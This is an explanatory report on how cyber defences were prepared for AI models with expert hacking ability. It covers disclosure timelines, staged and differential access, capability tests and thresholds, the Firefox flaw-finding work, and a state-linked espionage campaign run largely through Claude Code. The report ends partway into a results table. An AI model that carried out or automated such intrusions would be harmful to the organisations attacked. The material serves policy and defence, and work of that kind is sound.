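# Preparing cybersecurity defences for AI models with expert-level hacking ability

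## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

By 2026 some AI models could find and exploit errors in software about as well as top human experts. Preparing for such models mostly means correcting errors in software that people already depend on, and having the people who run that software install the corrections, before attackers with comparable models find the same errors. AI developers, governments, volunteers who maintain free software and organisations that only use it all took part in this work between 2025 and December 2026. They were trying to speed up a process that is decades older than the models, and many of its delays have little to do with AI.

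A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its design that an attacker could use to do harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, define this harm as reading or altering data without permission, or stopping a system from working. An error with no effect on security is an ordinary bug. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the software. This may be a large company's engineers or, in open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse), a few unpaid volunteers.

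A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about. Specialists use the term loosely. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings in circulation, and under one of them a flaw still counts as a zero-day if it becomes public before a fix exists, even when the maintainers have known about it for months. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of flaws between finders and software makers since 1988.)

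Each entry in the public catalogue is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record with its own number. The CVE Program authorises software companies, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams to assign the numbers. Many organisations learn what to patch from scanning tools, which draw on public databases that depend largely on CVE numbers. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that a patch without a number can therefore go unnoticed. The catalogue covers only flaws that someone has made public, so it always lags behind what finders know.

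### One invented flaw, from 2019 to 2025

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free library (a piece of reusable code) that opens image files. On 6 May 2019, one of them adds support for a new format and makes a mistake that nobody notices. Over the next few years, a photo-sharing website builds the library into its service, and a manufacturer builds it into the workstations that hospitals use to view scans.

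On 3 February 2025 a security researcher finds the mistake. She spends a week on triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has already reported it. On 10 February she writes privately to the maintainers and includes a small demonstration of the flaw. They reply two days later. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that software suppliers reply within two to three business days. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote that guide with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The maintainers then do their own triage, because reports are sometimes wrong and other reports are waiting. They write a patch, test that the library still opens ordinary images, and ask the researcher to confirm that the flaw is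 gone. On 17 March they publish the patch and a CVE record.

The maintainers have now finished, but most users are still exposed. The website's engineers rebuild their service with the patched library the next day, which protects every visitor at once. The manufacturer has to fit the new version into its own software and test it, and it ships an update on 2 June. During this wait, a fix exists but the products that contain the code do not have it yet. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, named this the "upstream patch gap". One hospital installs the manufacturer's update on Saturday 12 July, during a planned outage.

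The researcher holds back her full technical account until 1 May, 45 days after the patch. An attacker who wants to get into the hospital's workstations therefore has four periods to work in.

| Period | State of the flaw | Who could use it against the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2019 to 10 February 2025 (over five years) | Zero-day: the maintainers do not know | Anyone who finds it independently |
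| 10 February to 17 March 2025 (35 days) | The maintainers know; no patch exists | Anyone who finds it independently, or hears of it through a leak |
| 17 March to 1 May 2025 (45 days) | The patch is public; the full account is not | Anyone able to work out from the patch what it repairs |
| 1 May to 12 July 2025 (72 days) | The full account is public | Anyone able to follow the account |

The third period is dangerous because a patch shows a skilled reader where the old code was wrong. Before the patch was published on 17 March, an attacker had to search the whole library for a flaw that might not exist. *Disclosure Timing* reports that, in CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows only that some feature of a product contains a flaw can often find it. Publication therefore protects those who install the patch but endangers the rest until they install it too. This hospital took 117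 days to be protected, of which the manufacturer accounted for 77 and the hospital itself for 40.

Neither wait is necessarily due to negligence. The US standards agency's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists ordinary reasons why an organisation cannot patch at once. It may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first, update other software that works with the patched program, or train staff on a changed interface. Sometimes no patch will ever come because the supplier has stopped supporting the product. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that equipment with built-in software takes even longer to fix, since a repair can require new firmware (the software stored in the device) or a replacement device.

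### The 90-day clock

The researcher in the example followed coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately and allowing time for a patch before publishing details. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic described the usual deadline as 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Finders normally count the 90 days from their report, so hers would have ended on 11 May even without a patch. Because the maintainers released a patch on 17 March, the 45-day rule applied and she published on 1 May.

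Finders depart freely from this convention, and the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they met the deadline, gave users another 30 days to install it. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days. Under a rule adopted in October 2000, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). This period starts much earlier than the 45 days in the usual convention, which start after a patch. Most of these timetables no longer apply when there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic, for instance, aims to disclose such flaws within seven days, according to its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (Claude is the company's family of models).

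The most obvious benefit of delaying disclosure is that maintainers have time to write a fix that works and breaks nothing else. Users also benefit, provided that no attacker knows of the flaw yet, because they learn about it when the fix is available. Souppaya and Scarfone note that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because more attackers then start building exploits for it.

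But the delay also puts users at risk. If anyone had warned the hospital, it could have disconnected its workstations from the internet during the 35 days before the patch. An attacker who already knows about the flaw can keep using it against people who suspect nothing. CERT/CC points out that attackers have not agreed to wait. CISA warns in its guide that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the same flaw themselves and each additional party told about it could leak it.

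Finders set a deadline, rather than waiting for the maintainers to finish, because it gives them leverage. Project Zero (2019) reported that one software vendor responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over a seven-year period, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. The team that sets the deadlines chose these two examples and did not name the vendors, so they show that deadlines can work but not how often they do. The team rarely made exceptions, extending the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension covered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days.

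CERT/CC gives a different reason in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Without a responsible channel that leads to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must publish them themselves to force a repair, sometimes with a working exploit. CERT/CC also argues against a deadline shorter than 45 days because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Publication also leads administrators to install patches. Patching takes effort, and they tend to put it off until they see a justification, so a fix reaches far fewer machines when the supplier releases it without mentioning the flaw.

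Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw before users have the patch. If that chance is small, keeping the flaw secret for 90 days does little harm. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that AI models have made rediscovery much more likely, and in November 2026 both Anthropic and Project Zero announced shorter disclosure deadlines.

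### Why the same skill serves both sides

A dual-use capability helps both defenders and attackers, and the ability to find flaws in code is one of the clearest examples. The researcher who found the mistake in the image library had to read the code, notice where it did something its author had not intended, and work out what followed. A criminal would have used the same skill and taken the same steps. Her next step, confirming the flaw, also overlaps with attack. CISA's guide suggests that suppliers ask finders for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, which is also the beginning of an exploit. The guide distinguishes the researcher from the criminal by conduct. She should exploit the flaw only as far as she must to confirm it, copy no data and change nothing.

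Repairing a flaw requires the same understanding, since nobody can reliably correct an error without knowing how it arises. Maintainers must also keep the library working for everyone who relies on it, including people who use it in ways they never planned for, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works on one target and can ignore the rest of the program. But defenders have the advantage of being able to change the code. A good patch removes the flaw from every machine that installs it, no matter how many attackers know about the flaw.

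Training an AI model to find and fix software flaws also makes it good at much of what attackers do, and removing those attack skills would take away much of its ability to find and fix flaws. Developers can still decide who uses the model, when, and under what conditions.

### What a model speeds up

An expert-level model shortens discovery more than any other step. The mistake in the example went unnoticed for more than five years, mainly because few people had the skill and the time to look. A model can read the library whenever someone pays for the computing. It can also help with triage, write the demonstration and draft a patch. An attacker, though, can use a model to understand a published patch sooner.

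The steps after that still depend on people. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws. A month later, it reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch what the model found. Normally, the company's staff or an outside security firm reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity and checked whether a fix already existed before reporting it. Some maintainers asked to receive findings without those checks, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted findings by May. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some volunteer maintainers asked the company to slow down, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws kept growing through the year. Companies repaired their own code faster, largely because they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

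AI models shorten the installation of patches least. In the 2025 example, a model might cut the five years the flaw went undiscovered to days, and the 35 days of repair to a week or two. But the manufacturer must still test its workstation software, and the hospital must still find a Saturday when doctors can do without their scans. Unless they change how they work, the wait after the patch will still be 117 days, while attackers with their own models will need less of that time to build an exploit. Faster discovery can therefore leave the hospital worse off for a period, even though it ends up with better software.

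Most of the preparations between 2025 and the end of 2026 addressed one of three points in this process. With staged access, a developer releases a model or an ability to some users before others, under conditions, so that defenders can search their own code first. Their head start lasts until attackers get a similar ability. Work on patching capacity is meant to help people check vulnerabilities, patch them and install the patches faster, since finding flaws during the head start protects nobody unless they are also fixed. The third measure is support for under-resourced defenders, organisations such as small hospitals and water utilities with little money or staff for security. The hospital in the example had someone to notice the manufacturer's update and plan an outage around it, but many such organisations do not.

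## The 2025 case for giving defenders access first

Staged access temporarily withholds a useful tool from most defenders to keep it from attackers too. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on which side would gain more from the tool. In 2025 several researchers tried to answer this for models that could hack as well as human experts. No such model existed yet, and no developer tried staged access on a large scale until Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026, so the researchers reasoned from how attack and defence already worked and how models were improving.

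### Which side gains more

The offence-defence balance is the relative difficulty of attack and defence. In land warfare, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many specialists believe that attackers have the advantage in computer networks, though they have argued about it for decades. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) asked instead which side AI would help. Lohn collected nine existing arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, considered how better AI would affect each, and found gains and losses for both sides.

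Much of the defenders' advantage comes from controlling their own systems. They choose which programs to run, which connections to allow and which services are too risky to offer. They can also run the largest model they can afford on their own computers. An intruder has to use the victim's machines or send data out, and either may reveal the intrusion. In Lohn's example, a defender can easily search a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder can neither search it on the victim's machines nor copy it out without risking detection. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can download the code and search it on their own computers.

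Software companies have a further advantage because they can fix flaws that a model finds in a new version before releasing it to customers. Nobody then has to install a patch, and attackers have no patch to study.

Cost may favour attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run, so a company can use it everywhere, but the most capable AI models cost money each time they are used and do better when they run for longer. Withers (2025) warned in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that defenders might not be able to afford the best models for everything they have to protect. If a thorough search of one program cost $5,000, a company that relies on 400 programs would have to pay $2 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just one for $5,000. The problem mainly concerns the newest models, since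 the price of any given level of ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. The company may not have to pay for all 400 searches, because its suppliers and other users of the same programs can share what they find.

Mistakes also tend to harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose model fails nine times out of ten can often try again, while a defender whose model installs a faulty patch may shut down the business it was meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted companies in many other sectors. Organisations test patches before installing them to avoid such failures. Lohn expected AI to help more by speeding up these tests than by writing patches faster, since writing them had rarely been the main delay.

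Withers thought that AI had helped defenders on balance so far. The report gave more space to ways this could reverse because a reversal would be so damaging, not because the evidence for it was stronger. One possible cause was the automation of an entire attack, from choosing the target to doing the final damage. Sophisticated attacks had required months of preparation, which limited their use in war. In September 2025, Withers still considered a fully autonomous hacker speculative.

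The outcome also depends on how good the models become. Lohn described four levels of ability. At the first, where AI was in early 2025, it speeds up skilled people but makes too many mistakes to work alone. At the second, it reliably does routine work without supervision, such as following a long security checklist. At the third, expert level, it also matches the best humans at rare and creative work, including finding new flaws. At the fourth, it might surpass every human and be constrained only by hard limits. For example, it could not directly break software mathematically proved secure, though it could look for a false assumption behind the proof. AI might reach different levels at different tasks, such as finding flaws like an expert while still writing unreliable code.

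Lohn then considered three cases of access. In the first, a few organisations have the best models and control who uses them. In the second, only a few organisations offer such models, but they have too many customers to watch closely, or the people they turn away can go to a less careful provider. In the third, the models have spread so widely that nobody can restrict or observe their use.

If everyone had an expert-level model, a small hospital could set up its defences as well as a large bank. It might even become the harder target, since it has fewer machines to protect. But a criminal gang would gain skills that only the best state hackers had before. Lohn thought attackers would then often succeed, unless defenders had already found and fixed most of the flaws. Giving defenders the model first is meant to let them do that.

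### Differential access

Differential access means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A detailed framework for it appeared in June 2025, when developers mostly decided who could use a model by asking what criminals might do with it, and seldom asked which defenders could use it safely. Withholding a model from everyone leaves defenders unprepared if a hostile state builds or steals a similar one. The framework therefore has three approaches, and even the strictest normally lets some defenders benefit from the model. The open-weight models in the table are models whose files anyone can download and run.

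| Approach | Suitable for | Who can use the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, especially those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, with early trials, discounts or technical help for chosen defenders | Criminals can use it too, and nobody watches them closely |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk abilities | The public with full safeguards, and approved users with fewer | Checking users takes time and money, and small defenders may get the least |
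| Deny by Default | The highest-risk abilities, such as those that would give a small gang the power of a state's hackers | A few closely vetted organisations, or only the developer on their behalf | Most defenders go without |

To choose between them, a developer first measures what the model can do. The framework uses a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) through 2 (an apprentice) and 4 (an expert) to 5 and 6 (the hackers of a moderately or well-resourced state). The developer tests several kinds of skill and uses the highest score. It also has to account for extra tools or training that customers could add, which can make a model much more capable at little cost.

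Next, the developer sets a specific goal and looks for defenders who can achieve it. The framework rates them on criticality, meaning how much damage their failure would cause, and on maturity, meaning how secure they are and whether they have the staff to use the model. Keystone Defenders score high on both. They include Apple, with 2.35 billion active devices, Microsoft, the Linux project, Amazon's cloud business, large security firms, and government agencies such as CISA. When one of them fixes a flaw, it can protect many people at once. A break-in at such a company can also spread to its customers. Attackers who put malicious code into an update from the software maker SolarWinds reached about 18,000 organisations.

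Power and water companies usually run critical systems but have less mature security, and the framework would help them mostly through their suppliers and security firms. Independent researchers usually don't run critical systems, but many could use a model well straight away. However, there are too many to supervise easily, and they would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jumped. This may be hard to accept in a profession that has long valued openness. Favouring large companies might also raise problems under competition law.

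Finally, the choice depends on whether open-weight models can already do the same things. If they can, restrictions achieve little, and the developer might as well help defenders use its model. If they can't, the developer has to decide whether to give defenders the model, offer it through a security company, or run it itself and share the results. The framework also suggests that developers could agree on a standard head start, such as 90 days for major software makers to search their own products for vulnerabilities with a new model.

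### An example

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it scores 2 at spotting intruders in a network and 4 at finding flaws. The higher score counts, so the developer treats the model as an expert. No open-weight model is nearly as capable, so the developer rules out Promote Access, because an open release would give criminals an ability they do not have. But the model is less capable than a state's hackers, so the developer does not need Deny by Default. It chooses Manage Access, aiming to remove flaws from widely used operating systems before other models reach the same level.

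Suppose three companies and a security researcher with a good record apply to a developer for access to its model. The first company makes an operating system. It has the code, the engineers and a secure network, so it gets the model with few safeguards. The second, a regional power company, is just as important to the public, but it has nobody to run the model and cannot repair the software it buys from others. The developer turns it down and gives access to the third company, which makes the power company's control software. The researcher gets a version that will demonstrate a flaw but will not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version with a filter that blocks both.

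The operating-system maker's engineers must prove their identity each time they log in, and the developer records how they use the model. Their employer may well object, since the records could reveal customer data or flaws it has not yet patched. The framework suggests some technical ways to monitor use without exposing this information, but the two sides would still have to agree on how much the developer may see.

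This arrangement resembles one of the framework's four sample schemes, in which a small group of Keystone Defenders uses a model to find flaws in its own products, preferably before releasing them. If the developer's next model scored 5, the developer would probably switch to another of the schemes, under Deny by Default. It would keep the model to itself, simulate a state's attack on the operating-system maker, and report the weaknesses it found. The model would then be less likely to leak through a customer, but the operating-system maker would have to let an outsider into its most sensitive systems.

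### Finding out which part of an attack gets easier

Using a model's highest score to decide who gets access is cautious, but defenders learn little from that score about what to prepare for. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more informative kind of test that would examine models at every stage of an attack, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or damage. Most existing tests were hacking puzzles or knowledge quizzes. A good score on a puzzle shows that a model has a skill, but a hospital cannot tell from the score whether to change its software, monitoring or staff training.

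The DeepMind team borrowed an idea from how economists measure inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the team proposed tracking the effort needed to carry out a basket of typical attacks. They chose seven representative patterns from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. For each stage of a pattern, they considered how much time, labour and knowledge a human attacker would need, and how easily the attacker could repeat it against other targets. The stages that are hard for humans limit who can finish an attack. If AI makes one of them much easier, many more people may be able to finish, whereas AI help with a stage that was already easy matters much less. Defenders should therefore first strengthen the hard stages that AI makes easier.

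The team then wrote 50 new challenges and gave them to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 12, including 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack or give significant help with a serious one. That result describes one early model. The team also found that other researchers had paid much attention to breaking in and little to the later stages, in which an intruder stays hidden. If AI makes hiding easier, companies that watch networks for intruders need early access, just as companies that write software do.

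Any scheme that relies on test scores can go wrong if the tests are hasty, because a developer that underestimates its model would release it too widely. Withers cites Google researchers who raised models' performance on a flaw-finding test twentyfold by giving them ordinary coding tools and letting them correct their own mistakes. The independent evaluator METR had only six days to examine OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, and thought the model's performance could still be improved substantially.

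### What early access depends on

Defenders have to repair what they find before their head start ends. In the earlier image library example, a 90-day head start beginning with the researcher's report would have run out two months before the hospital installed its update. The photo-sharing website, which had the patch after 36 days, would have been safe. This is a good reason to give access first to companies that can repair their own systems, but it also means early access does least for organisations that already patch slowly.

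Many break-ins also have little to do with flaws in code. In five well-known attacks on pipelines, power grids, water systems and other infrastructure between 2015 and 2021, the main weakness was how the victims had set up their systems. Colonial Pipeline, for instance, had a remote connection that did not require a second proof of identity, so a model that searches code for flaws would not have protected it. The five attacks were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common this problem is.

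The developer must also be able to keep the model from everyone else. Each organisation with access becomes a target, since a thief might steal an employee's login. Theft of the model itself would be worse, because the developer can cancel a login but cannot recall a copy. Withers noted Anthropic's admission that its systems could not yet withstand the most advanced state attackers, and thought its competitors were probably no safer. Under Manage Access the public uses a restricted version of the same model, so the restrictions have to hold too. In September 2025 no known method of restricting a model was robust, and even moderately skilled adversaries could get around the existing ones.

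Finally, defenders need enough time before rivals' models catch up. Withers put foreign and open-weight models "mere months" behind the leading American ones. It also matters whether the rivals' models will find the same flaws. A less skilled human researcher sometimes notices a flaw that a better one has missed. If a stronger AI model finds everything that a weaker one can, defenders can use their head start to fix every flaw the weaker model would have found. Withers did not know whether stronger models do this and recommended that evaluators test it.

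If the overlap is incomplete, even a small gap helps attackers. Suppose that defenders have patched 99% of the flaws that a rival's model could find. An attacker who uses that model to find 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one that still works. The patches make the attack more expensive, since the attacker has to find about 100 flaws for each usable one, but the attacker may be willing to pay for that search if the target is valuable enough.

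### Training AI to attack

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026), Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued that restrictions on models would fail. Nobody can update the safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers, and a model that a company keeps private may leak, or others may build something similar. They also argued that attackers do not need an expert-level model. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools) can try thousands of targets cheaply, so a criminal can make money even if most attempts fail. Small and neglected systems that were never worth a skilled hacker's time would become worth attacking.

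They proposed that defenders build agents that attack, and use them on their own systems first. Companies already pay human testers to break into their networks, but there are too few testers to match automated attackers. An agent that only looks for flaws may produce a long list, while one that also tries to exploit them can show which flaws an attacker is most likely to use, so that the company can repair those first.

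Under the proposal's conditions, researchers should build tests that cover the whole course of an attack, much as Rodriguez and colleagues had suggested, and train agents specifically to find flaws in real software. These agents should work only in audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. Developers should then use what the agents discover to train separate agents that can only defend.

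These conditions would be hard to meet. By the paper's reasoning, an attacking agent inside a cyber range could leak like any other private model, and would be more dangerous than most if it did. It is also unclear whether anyone can make an agent that only defends, because attack and defence skills overlap so much. Attempts to remove one ability from a model often damage related ones, as Withers reported.

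In practice, the disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A developer that followed Deny by Default might already use a powerful model to attack consenting companies and tell them what it found. Zhuo and colleagues would go further and train models for this purpose. The risk of training them is easier to justify if criminals will soon have such models anyway, because waiting would leave defenders less time to prepare. If criminals are years from having them, training one creates something worth stealing that might not otherwise have existed.

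## August 2025 to March 2026: tests bring the deadline closer

In mid-2025 nobody knew how soon criminals would have an expert-level hacking model. The Gemini model that Google DeepMind tested early that year was far from that level. Over the next several months other groups tested stronger models on harder tasks, and most found rapid progress in both repairing and attacking software. Because of these results, at least one large developer, OpenAI, began to treat expert-level attack skill as a possibility for its next release. By the end of 2026 newer models had overtaken all the models these groups tested.

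### A contest in finding and repairing flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent two years running the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It began with 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including image libraries and medical software. They based most of these on past flaws but wrote them afresh so that no AI model could have memorised the answers. The systems ran for about 143 hours. They earned points for demonstrating a flaw and more for repairing it, and inaccurate submissions reduced their scores. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

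The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. DARPA compared this cost with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison favours the AI systems because a bounty pays for a real flaw, while the $152 paid for an attempt that might find nothing and excluded the cost of building the systems.

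Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers credited most of this gain to language models. The models helped most when an input had to follow complicated rules or when the system knew which lines of code had just changed.

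Reliability explained much of the final ranking. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working all week while others broke down. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably filled the disks of the systems that finished second and third and crippled them. A low score in this contest therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system's AI was weak.

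The results for patches are more worrying. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, repair the same flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but human experts judged 20 of them wrong. Some wrong patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. The two top teams did better, but about 16% and 21% of their submitted patches were still wrong. Maintainers therefore still have to review each patch, and the 45 minutes it took to write one does not include that work.

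The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, when it announced the results; Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this second round ended in March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

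### Tests of attack skill

Most tests of attack skill are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed system to read a hidden piece of text (the flag). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on these challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It attributed much of the improvement to the newer model's ability to continue a long task after filling its working memory.

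According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the 76% is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts. It does not mean that the model usually succeeded. The measure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but less so to one whose first failure would raise an alarm. The challenges were also public, so the model may have seen some of the solutions in training.

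Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, examined the same model for OpenAI and found it no better than GPT-5. It solved none of six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. But Irregular's testers had little time to experiment with the feature for long tasks, and OpenAI thought the improvement depended on that feature. Both results can be right, and a defender who saw only one would have been misled about how close the danger was.

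In December 2025 Irregular published results from private tests it had run on several developers' leading models. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that success on Irregular's hardest tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Leading experts designed these tasks, which require finding flaws and building working exploits for them. Irregular keeps the tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, which also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the tasks are. Each point on the graph averages the best models of the time, run with the supporting software testers used then, so some of the rise came from better tools around the models.

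Even the best of these models struggled in large, untidy networks. They often chose a sensible next command but lost track of the overall plan, or failed to change course when an approach stopped working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range, "The Last Ones", to measure this longer kind of work. It simulates a company's network and an attack of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before April 2026, completed 16 steps on average over ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. (Mythos Preview itself, in April, was the first to reach the end.)

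AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The models were still improving when they reached this limit. A test with a lower token limit can therefore make the same model look much weaker. AISI and Irregular documented this problem in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

The range was also easier than most real networks because it had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. AISI therefore could not tell whether they would succeed against a well-defended company, but many companies are not well defended. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* reached the same conclusion as Zhuo and colleagues, that small companies could become worth attacking. For this to happen, AI would only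 have to make the steps that need rare experts cheap enough to repeat, not automate a whole attack.

### Firefox and an espionage campaign

In early 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, a web browser with hundreds of millions of users and one of the best-tested open-source programs. The model could rediscover many old Firefox flaws, but it might have read about them in training, so the researchers then asked it to find unreported flaws in the current version (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

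The model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. While the researchers were confirming it and writing to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked the researchers to send everything at once without checking each finding. In two weeks, they searched nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, which led to 22 recognised vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes reached users in the next version, Firefox 148. Some of the reports had nothing to do with security, but Mozilla had engineers to sort through them. A small project, such as an image library maintained by two volunteers, would have had much more trouble handling 112 reports in two weeks.

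The researchers also asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. After several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it succeeded with two flaws, and only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage because Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that this advantage was unlikely to last very long.

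Attackers were already using such models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, and Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* calls it the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly planned and executed. But Irregular pointed out that people still picked the targets, checked the results and made the important decisions. The 10 to 20% of the work that the AI did not do may have been the part that needed experts. The model also sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. The campaign fell short of the fully autonomous hacking that Withers had considered speculative in September, though it used a commercial product that anyone could buy.

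### Where developers draw the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Many developers have set one for hacking. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, and the company gave no model the upper rating until later in 2026. The table paraphrases these and three thresholds from other companies, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists them. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies in the table.)

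| Threshold | A model crosses it if it can |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove what now limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
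| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as those that use new combinations of zero-days or large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate exploits for them |
| Meta, first of three | Automate the complete takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as installing every patch |

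Irregular's *Offense at Scale* described the leading laboratories' thresholds as similar, but although the laboratories agree on the general danger, a model could cross one threshold and not another. Amazon's depends on who is using the model, whereas Meta's depends on how well defended the target is. OpenAI has described its own High level in two ways. Its December 2025 description included models that "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions, so a model that only helped a human intruder might qualify. The wording in the table emphasises automation more.

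The Frontier Model Forum explained why more exact lines are hard to draw. Terms such as "significantly" and "well-defended" have no agreed meaning. The standard changes over time, because an ability that is advanced today may be an ordinary defensive tool in a few years. A threshold based on the ability to find flaws will also restrict some of the models that defenders most want.

A developer could avoid these problems by measuring something simpler, such as the computing power used in training, but more computing power does not always produce a more dangerous model. It could also try to estimate the expected harm, which is what it actually cares about, but nobody can yet do this reliably. Most companies have compromised by measuring ability, though they still have to decide which scores on which tests are enough.

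### Why OpenAI rated a model High without proof

OpenAI faced this decision in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do large-scale damage or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill and set a minimum score on each test. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), alongside the results for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

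| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test omits |
|---|---|---|---|
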